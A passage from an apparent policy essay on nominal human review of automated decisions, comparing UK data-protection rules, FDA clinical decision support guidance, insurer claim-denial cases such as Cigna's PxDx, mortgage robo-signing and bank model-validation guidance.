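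Firms also have to believe that the regulator will catch them. In June 2026, critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints, called its new system for sorting them a "digital bin" and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Complaints are one of the main ways a regulator could learn about nominal review, and a candidate who believes that a manager rejected her has little reason to complain. If the lender puts its chance of a €10 million fine below about 0.3% a year, it still expects to save money by clicking.

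### Decisions that stay outside the safeguards

Substantive review also takes a decision outside Article 22C. If a clerk reads the plumber's file properly and then follows the software's advice, the plumber has no right under that Article to be told about the decision or to ask for a second look. This makes sense if the clerk formed her own view, but the lack of these rights matters a good deal if the software's recommendation shaped her view.

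In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The Committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time they have.

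The Committee's proposals on disclosure could do more to change firms' incentives. It wants a new AI Bill that would require organisations to state when they use AI systems with significant effects on people and explain what the systems are for (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). As described, that duty would apply whether or not a person took part in the decision. The bank would have to tell the plumber about its software however long the clerk spent on his file. Her signature would no longer help the bank hide the automation, but it would still let the bank avoid the right to human intervention. These are only recommendations, and the government had two months to respond.

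Officials who act on AI advice already have other obligations. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that many public-sector decisions outside Article 22 still require human review and transparency. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that public authorities must also investigate the software they rely on.

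Huq's argument builds on the *Tameside* case from the 1970s, in which the education secretary ordered a council to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. The secretary thought the council couldn't select grammar school pupils in time because teachers were refusing to help. But he hadn't found out whether it could manage without their help, and Lord Diplock considered that he hadn't informed himself adequately. The case established a duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. Huq thinks that when AI materially influences a decision, those inquiries should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the individual case.

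On this view, a benefits official may act unlawfully by following software if nobody has asked how often it is wrong, even if her involvement keeps the decision outside Article 22C. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the existing standard can become demanding enough, because when an authority depends heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

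An authority might satisfy this duty by testing its software thoroughly, even if its officials approve individual files with little review. The duty applies only to public authorities, so it doesn't help the plumber against a private bank.

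## How do US rules on clinical decision support treat the clinician's review?

Under US law, software that recommends a test or treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if its developer gives clinicians the means to check the recommendation. The exemption doesn't require clinicians to check the recommendation or anyone to sign off on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require developers to obtain clearance or approval before selling them. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act changed the legal definition of a device to leave out some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide how to care for a patient. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has to meet all four of its criteria:

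1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

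The first criterion keeps a lot of medical AI under regulation. The software that checked the stroke patient's scan for bleeding would be a device however well it explained its result, because it analyses images. The third gives developers a reason to put a clinician between the software and the patient. If a developer shows the same recommendation directly to patients, the software is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk apps. (The government can also end the exemption for a particular product if it finds, after a period for comment, that the product is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.)

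### What the fourth criterion tests

The FDA explains its interpretation of the criteria in nonbinding guidance. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients and users it is meant for, what data it needs, and how it was built and validated. It also recommends that the software show anything about the individual patient that is relevant to its output, including missing data.

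One of the FDA's examples of a product that fails this test is software that reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developer tells clinicians that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA would still regulate the software as a device, because clinicians can't see what information it took from the records, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables mattered most to the result.

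But the FDA judges the product by what it lets a clinician do. The guidance gives five detailed examples of these disclosures, and in each the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The agency doesn't ask developers to check that expectation against staffing at the hospitals that buy the software. It notes that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the explanation. But at a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on how to do this. At an earlier webinar, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), someone asked where clinicians would get their training, and an official replied that the agency "does not regulate the practice of medicine".

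Suppose clinicians need three minutes to read the basis for each recommendation, but their hospital's schedule leaves them five seconds. Their review is nominal, but the developer keeps its exemption because the software still shows everything a careful clinician would need. A doctor's lack of time weighs against exempting the software if her patient is deteriorating, but not if she is busy with forty other patients.

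A similar rule for lending would exempt the bank's software if the clerk's screen displayed the reasons for refusing the plumber, even if the clerk never read them. The ICO's test for British firms is stricter because it depends on what the reviewer does.

Under the Cures Act, the developer also gets the exemption while the hospital pays for the clinicians' time. By contrast, a bank that uses nominal review to avoid Article 22 both pays the clerk and benefits from the clerk's approval. The hospital may still skimp on review to save money, but it would have that motive without the Act, and pretending to review doesn't protect the exemption. The rule is therefore weak evidence that oversight rules increase the number of sign-offs.

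The US rule is more relevant to the claim that nominal review can be worse than no rule. Congress exempted some software from FDA review on the condition that clinicians could check the recommendations themselves. If clinicians don't have time to do this, there may be no independent check. How much patients lose depends on how many errors the FDA would have caught and how many of these products would have reached hospitals if they had needed its approval.

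### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript by the company Innolitics, preserves the older text. The four criteria in the statute stayed the same, but the FDA changed how it applies them.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent decisions** | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
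| **A single recommendation or risk score** | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| **Automation bias** | A reason to regulate both single recommendations and urgent uses | A reason to regulate urgent uses |
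| **Explaining the algorithm** | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, which could include the logic or methods |

The change on urgent decisions makes little difference by itself, since software that fails any one criterion is a device. But it does limit the FDA's new leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation. That leniency covers only failures of the third criterion, and software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, so it remains regulated.

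The change on single recommendations matters more. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than a clinician who sees a list. The 2026 guidance omits that argument. The FDA still defines automation bias, warns that urgency makes it worse, and considers how automated the software is. But it now declines to regulate some software that gives a single recommendation, the kind it had thought most likely to produce unthinking agreement.

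There is a reasonable case for doing so. At the 2022 webinar, a participant asked how many treatment options a list needed. An official replied that the FDA didn't specify a number and that it "might be a couple, a few". A developer whose software had found the only sensible treatment could therefore have met the third criterion by adding a second option that no doctor would choose, which would have given the clinician more to read but no more real choice. The new policy gives developers less reason to pad the list. However, it relies on the developer being right that only one option is appropriate, and the clinician is supposed to catch the developer's mistakes of this sort.

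Policy is a likelier explanation for the FDA's change of position than new research, since both versions of the guidance cite the same 2004 conference paper on automation bias. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) report in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* that the agency described the guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Cancer treatment software shows how much the FDA has changed what it counts as a device. In 2022 the FDA listed as a device any software that used a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy results to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. In 2026 it removed that example and added one in which software uses the same information to tell a clinician that the patient belongs to the group for which a drug is approved. If that software meets the fourth criterion, it isn't a device.

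The new advice on disclosure could help or hurt the clinician's review. The FDA now warns developers against information overload and wants them to put the details that matter most to the decision first. A doctor with three minutes is more likely to read half a page than a technical report. But if a developer describes only the software's "general approach", the doctor may learn that it uses machine learning without learning why it ranked one treatment above another. The FDA still thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to their patient.

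Even very complex software can meet the criteria. An official said in 2022 that deep neural networks could, and another said in March 2026 that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review. No one could follow every calculation inside such a model, so in practice the clinician reviews the inputs, the sources and the validation results.

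### A sepsis warning under both versions

Suppose a developer sells software that reads diagnoses, laboratory results and routine vital signs from a patient's record and sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the 2022 guidance, the software is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, either of which is enough to fail the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance it is still a device, and the FDA now lists the fourth criterion as a reason too. A better explanation on the screen wouldn't change this, because the clinician may have to act before she can read it. Here the FDA does guard against nominal review, by not relying on a check that no clinician would have time to make.

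Now suppose the developer replaces the alarm with a score that shows a surgeon, while planning an operation, the patient's risk of sepsis in the month afterward. In 2022 the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so this software would also have been a device unless it made only a simple calculation that doctors already used routinely. In 2026 the FDA would probably not regulate it, provided that a single score is clinically appropriate and the surgeon can review the basis for it. The agency gives a similar example of software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

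A score for the next 24 hours is harder to classify. In the FDA's example, a prediction of heart attacks and similar events within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion because the clinician wouldn't have enough time to consider its basis. But an official said at the March town hall that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. Use in intensive care doesn't determine the classification either. The developer would have to argue that clinicians could read and weigh the explanation before they needed to act.

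The software's input data also matter. If the developer fed it hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings, the FDA would treat them as a pattern, and the software would fail the first criterion under both versions, even if it predicted sepsis a month ahead.

### Do developers design products to avoid regulation?

An FDA official said at the 2022 webinar that some developers might use the agency's recommendations to adjust their products and "choose that non-device path", while others would seek authorisation.

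At that webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke came close to describing a workaround. He pointed out that if a clinician needs a certain amount of time to read the relevant literature, a developer can make the software predict further ahead than that. He asked how to train algorithms so that decisions wouldn't count as time-critical, and whether the FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. The official said there was no single cutoff, but that anyone aiming for the exemption should make sure the software gave recommendations and not a specific diagnosis or an alarm about a life-threatening condition.

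Lawyers also advise on which features qualify. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) tells investors, counsel and product leaders to look for software that relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands and makes its reasoning clear.

This is thin evidence about developers' motives. It shows that people in the industry know where the exemption ends and ask how to stay within it, but not how many products they have redesigned or relabelled, or why. A developer that adds sources and alternatives to qualify for the exemption is also doing what Congress wanted. A longer prediction window is more ambiguous, because it may give doctors time to think or may just change the label on a warning that they will act on immediately.

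Hospital software could log how often clinicians open the explanation and how often they override the recommendation. Neither version of the guidance makes the exemption depend on these figures or calls for developers to report them. The figures would also need careful interpretation, since a tired junior doctor may open the explanation without reading it, and a kidney specialist may skip it because she already knows the guideline it cites. A low viewing rate would be more worrying when users couldn't already know the basis for the recommendation, as with a score from a newly trained model.

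### The argument over the exemption

According to an official at the 2022 webinar, Congress recognised in the Cures Act that certain digital health products were low-risk, and the FDA had already chosen not to enforce its rules for many of them. For example, software that lists treatments from a published guideline and links to it does roughly what a reference book does. Requiring its developer to seek approval could delay a useful tool without making patients much safer.

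Many developers thought the 2022 guidance took back part of the exemption Congress had given them. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found that the guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson objected to the test for time-critical decisions, arguing that it isn't in the statute and that the guidance effectively handcuffed both developers and doctors. Other critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

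The time test is a fair reading of the fourth criterion, because a clinician can't independently review something she has no time to read. Thompson is right, though, that none of the four criteria mentions time. The test was harder to justify under the third criterion, where the FDA no longer applies it.

The FDA may also have had a practical reason for the 2022 tightening. It had earlier proposed to leave some low-risk software alone even if clinicians couldn't evaluate the basis for its recommendations, but then dropped the idea. Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm, suggested the agency may have been reacting to concerns about the accuracy of decision support built into electronic health records.

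The main difficulty with relying on the clinician is that she can't easily tell how often the software is wrong, even if she may be able to tell that a recommendation doesn't suit her patient. If the software makes mistakes in 2% of cases, a clinician who sees 50 recommendations should expect one mistake, and if the rate is 4%, she should expect two. Even if she noticed every mistake, she couldn't reliably tell the two rates apart. The developer can test the software on thousands of cases, and a regulator can examine the results. A clinician who relies on the developer's summary of its validation studies has to trust that the summary is fair.

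The same disagreement has since extended to generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do, but asks the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Depending on how the FDA measures independence, a developer might be able to lower a device's risk rating by adding a button for a clinician to press. That would create another incentive for nominal review unless the agency also considered whether the clinician had time to review the device's output.

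Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that organisations representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Providers have a financial interest in this change, since they may have to pay when a patient sues. But the argument applies even more strongly to exempt software, which can reach a hospital without any FDA review.

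## What happened where a professional's signature was already required?

American health insurers and mortgage lenders had to get a named person's judgement long before AI oversight became a political issue, and both had thousands of cases a month to process. The FDA's exemption, by contrast, doesn't require a clinician to sign anything.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A health insurer can refuse to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna did this. Laws in many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, known as a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. State regulators told the reporters they expected medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their expertise.

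Cigna had a faster method called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's list, the software marked the claim for denial, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and a doctor who used to work at Cigna told the reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

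In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a follow-up article, ProPublica attributes these figures to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers listed under "PxDx" were denials. ProPublica doesn't explain when the timing of a review started and ended. The average may also include claims that no doctor looked at, since someone who clears 50 claims in ten seconds probably hasn't looked at most of them.

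At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. At the ten minutes per case that the invented lender needed for substantive review, Cigna would have needed about 150 full-time doctors for the same two months. Three directors accounted for about 264,000 of the denials.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna sent him a denial letter signed by a medical director who had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. The test had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer read his records and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

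### What the signature saved

Cigna's savings from PxDx came mainly from denying small claims it had previously paid without review, not from replacing careful reviews with careless ones. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna had paid many such claims because an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, could cost a few hundred dollars, which was often more than the claim was worth. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny.

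In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was then paying for every such test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If an ordinary review had cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved, so Cigna would have done better to keep paying without review.

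The requirement for a doctor's judgement therefore protected patients with small claims only until a signature cost so little that denying those claims became profitable. This fits the cost argument closely but doesn't show that the requirement made patients worse off. Without it, Cigna could have let the software deny claims on its own and saved the 100 hours as well.

The signature might still have done some harm of its own by discouraging appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. (A congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, appealed about a fifth of denials and won about 80% of those appeals. But these were refusals to approve care in advance, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figures say little about how many PxDx denials were wrong.)

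### Cigna's reply

In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and was used only after patients had received them, so it never denied anyone care. It also said patients who used doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't have received a bill. On a page about the process, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, medical directors review the rest, and any savings go to its clients, such as employers. If the 94% held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims, so Cigna's figure and ProPublica's can both be right.

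Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. Cigna says that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial.

Cigna's better argument is that some claims leave a doctor little to judge. If a policy covers chemical peels only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, spending ten minutes on the patient's file may add nothing. But Cigna told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, a kind of denial that state rules reserve for a doctor's judgement. Van Terheyden's case shows that the codes on a claim can miss information relevant to that judgement.

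ProPublica also reports that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says the directors had no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica doesn't report one. But measuring directors on speed still gives them a reason not to open files.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary, and California law lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny a request on those grounds. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, since they were the ones who used PxDx.

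Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the plan's promise to mean that software may make the decision as long as a doctor "pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

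The judge was ruling on what the words require. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because they couldn't rebut Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on them. Apparently they couldn't tell whether software had screened their insurance claims.

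In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an algorithm. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in a similar position, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

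### UnitedHealth and naviHealth

The second insurance dispute concerns larger bills. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients in Medicare Advantage plans, or their estates, allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care.

UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). No court has ruled on who is right.

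Federal Medicare law overrode several of the patients' state-law claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on a promise. An insurer could avoid similar claims in future by leaving that promise out of its documents, but it couldn't avoid a statutory requirement that way.

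The March 2026 order also lets the patients seek the kind of evidence needed to support the cost argument. UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions and on the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth. It must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and documents from the internal board that reviewed its AI. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. UnitedHealth told the court that the decisions to end coverage had involved thousands of current and former employees.

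The court cited an October 2024 report by Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether doctors read the files, because a company that told careful doctors to apply stricter criteria would also deny more claims.

In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class, and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may move, because at a hearing on 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose later deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

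### Robo-signing

Mortgage lenders produced nominal review on a large scale without AI. In roughly half of US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit, signed before a notary, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge of the lender's records that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain amount. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

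Lawyers for homeowners questioned the people who signed foreclosure documents. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else at work. Erica Johnson-Seck, who signed for the lender IndyMac, said she signed about 750 a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each. Xee Moua of Wells Fargo signed up to 500 a day and testified that she checked only her own name and title.

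Automation bias can't explain what these employees did, because they weren't deferring to a machine's recommendation. Staff costs don't explain it well either. At ten minutes per document, GMAC would have needed about ten people to do Stephan's signing, a small expense for a lender of its size. Its managers may have worried more about delays to foreclosures. They may also have thought of the affidavits as a formality, because most of the borrowers had stopped paying.

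Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. They also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial repayment plan. Like the clerk who confirms the plumber's refusal in five seconds, the signers usually reached the same result as a careful reviewer would have. The homeowners who suffered were the few whose files contained a problem that a careful reviewer would have noticed.

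In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement covered careless signatures and many other abuses, such as mishandled requests for easier repayment terms, so the sum can't be attributed to the signatures alone. Its terms addressed the causes of careless signing. Signers had to review the records themselves, and servicers had to employ enough people to give each signer reasonable time. Servicers also could not pay incentives that rewarded speed over care, and they had to test samples of their files under an independent monitor.

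Nominal review had by then been routine at large firms for years. A Florida judge sanctioned GMAC in 2006 because the person signing its affidavits hadn't verified them. GMAC responded with a written policy, yet three years later Stephan was signing 10,000 documents a month. Cigna adopted its review system more than a decade before ProPublica wrote about it. Outsiders learned about PxDx from leaked documents and former employees, and about robo-signing from sworn testimony, rather than from routine inspections. This supports the premise that nominal review is hard to see from outside, although it was easy enough to prove once a lawyer could question the signers under oath.

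But these cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how common nominal review is among insurers or lenders in general. They are also weak evidence that the signature requirement caused the carelessness. The requirement explains why someone signed, but to show that it made reviews worse, we would need firms that examined such cases carefully until the law demanded a signature. Cigna is not an example, because it had been paying its small claims without reading them.

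### California's SB 1120 and later laws

State legislators responded to the insurance stories with new laws. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to do so.

Much of this repeats a rule already in force when Cigna's doctors were signing batches. SB 1120 adds that the clinician must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If the former employees are right that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, their reviews would fall short of that requirement however long they took. The law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes.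 Regulators may inspect the tools. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it doesn't require insurers to report how often clinicians disagree with the software.

Other states have chosen different wording:

- Arizona's 2025 law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This regulates the quality of the review.
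- Nebraska's forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial. Like GDPR Article 22, it invites the argument that a doctor's click is enough to make the AI no longer the sole basis.
- Texas's bars automated systems from making such a denial even in part, but allows them for administrative support. An insurer therefore has a reason to describe its software as support, as British employers did with their recruitment tools.

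If regulators enforced SB 1120 strictly, insurers would probably pay more small claims instead of hiring hundreds of doctors, since a proper review can cost more than the claim. That would help patients such as van Terheyden, but insurers would also pay for more unnecessary tests, and employers and patients would eventually pay for those through higher premiums.

Public penalties for nominal review under these laws are hard to find so far. After ProPublica's report, insurance departments in several states said they would look more closely at Cigna, and two accreditation bodies opened investigations. The best early guide to how a court might read SB 1120 is Judge Drozd's ruling on the older California rule, which specifies who may deny a request but not how. He still thought that 1.2-second reviews, if proved, would violate it. That suggests the old wording already prohibited nominal review,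 and that patients mainly lacked someone to check that insurers complied.

State laws also leave large gaps. They generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. They don't govern Medicare Advantage either. Federal rules for that program require insurers to consider the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or another qualified professional review a denial on medical grounds before issuing it. UnitedHealth says its doctors review these denials.

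## Why did bank supervisors ask about reviewers' incentives?

Laws such as California's SB 1120 specify who must review a decision and what that person must consider. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also asked whether the reviewer had any reason to look for mistakes. They did so in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7, which covers people who check models, not those who check individual customers' cases.

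### Checking the model instead of the case

The two agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on wrong output or use a model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank misuses a sound model if it builds the model on the records of salaried employees and then applies it to self-employed workers.

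A clerk who opens the plumber's file checks whether this refusal is right, while a validator checks how far the bank can trust the model behind all its refusals. The model's reliability matters even more where a score largely settles the outcome, as in the *SCHUFA* case. The validator examines the model's design and data, monitors its performance in use, and compares its predictions with what borrowers went on to do. If the model gave seasonal workers a 6% chance of default and only 2% of them defaulted, it overestimated their risk.

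One correction of that kind can fix many decisions. Suppose the invented lender employs two validators for 1,700 hours each a year at €60 an hour, and their corrections prevent 500 of its 2,000 annual errors. That costs €204,000, or €408 per error prevented, about half the €840 it costs when clerks spend ten minutes on every file instead of five seconds. But €408 is still more than the €300 the lender expects to pay for each error, so a lender that counted only its own costs wouldn't hire the validators, just as it wouldn't pay for the longer reviews.

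Validators who compare predictions with outcomes also find bad approvals much more readily than wrong refusals, which matters to the plumber. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Validators can partly get round this by using credit bureau data, which the agencies mention as a benchmark, to check how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

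Clerks can also help validators test the model. The agencies told banks to track and analyse overrides, and to treat a high override rate as a likely sign that the model needs revision. This works only if clerks read the files. If a clerk confirms each result in five seconds, the validators get a record of near-perfect agreement, which they might mistake for evidence that the model is good.

### What effective challenge requires

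The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Bank supervisors thought reviewers have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay and company culture support them. They said validators generally shouldn't have built the model, use it or have a stake in whether it passes. They also suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it was.

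Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence means explicit authority to challenge developers and a boss with enough standing to get problems fixed. A bank could show influence by citing models it had changed because of a validation.

The agencies also warned banks not to rely on complaints from the staff who use a model. Users may object only weakly to a model if changing it would hurt their part of the business, and they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending team with sales targets would complain if a model refused too many applicants but say little if it approved too many.

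SR 11-7 deals with the incentive problem more directly than a rule that a person must review each decision. A lender can obey the wording of such a rule while paying its reviewer for speed and having her report to a manager whose targets her objections might hurt. An examiner applying SR 11-7 would want to know who sets the reviewer's pay, what they reward, and what happened the last time she objected. The examiner could check the answers against performance reviews and the history of changes to the bank's models, without having to guess how carefully anyone had thought.

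Validation is also easier to check than a clerk's attention, because a validator writes down her tests and another expert can rerun them. A bank can therefore base her bonus on the quality of her tests rather than on rare errors in the final decisions, which avoids part of the problem that Yin and colleagues analysed.

But banks can fake independence as well. A separate reporting line is the kind of visible structure that Edelman called symbolic. The agencies seem to have anticipated this, since they said independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". The bank also still employs both the developers and the validators, so separation protects validators from the developers better than it protects them from a chief executive who wants the model to pass.

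### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase provided an unplanned test of these ideas nine months after the agencies published them. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had made very large bets with credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed the bets the London Whale. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news report reposted by Better Markets, says the bets lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012 and partly blames a formula that understated the risk.

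That formula was part of a model for calculating value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012 the office's growing VaR pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit, while the office's staff pressed the bank's Model Review Group to approve a new model the office had developed. The group approved it at the end of the month. The office's reported VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, as a US Senate subcommittee found in its March 2013 report on the losses.

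JPMorgan's task force had described the new model's flaws two months earlier. The developer had never built a VaR model before, and the bank hadn't given him the support he asked for. He reported to a trader in the office whose risk he was measuring. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff loaded with data by hand.

One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result should have been 10/105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility where it occurred, and so lowered the VaR, but the task force couldn't determine by how much.

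The review group did more than sign off. It noticed that the manual process was prone to error and gave the office a plan to automate the calculations, which the office never carried out. But the group accepted limited back-testing, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. It also didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so would be more accurate. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried because of the pressure.

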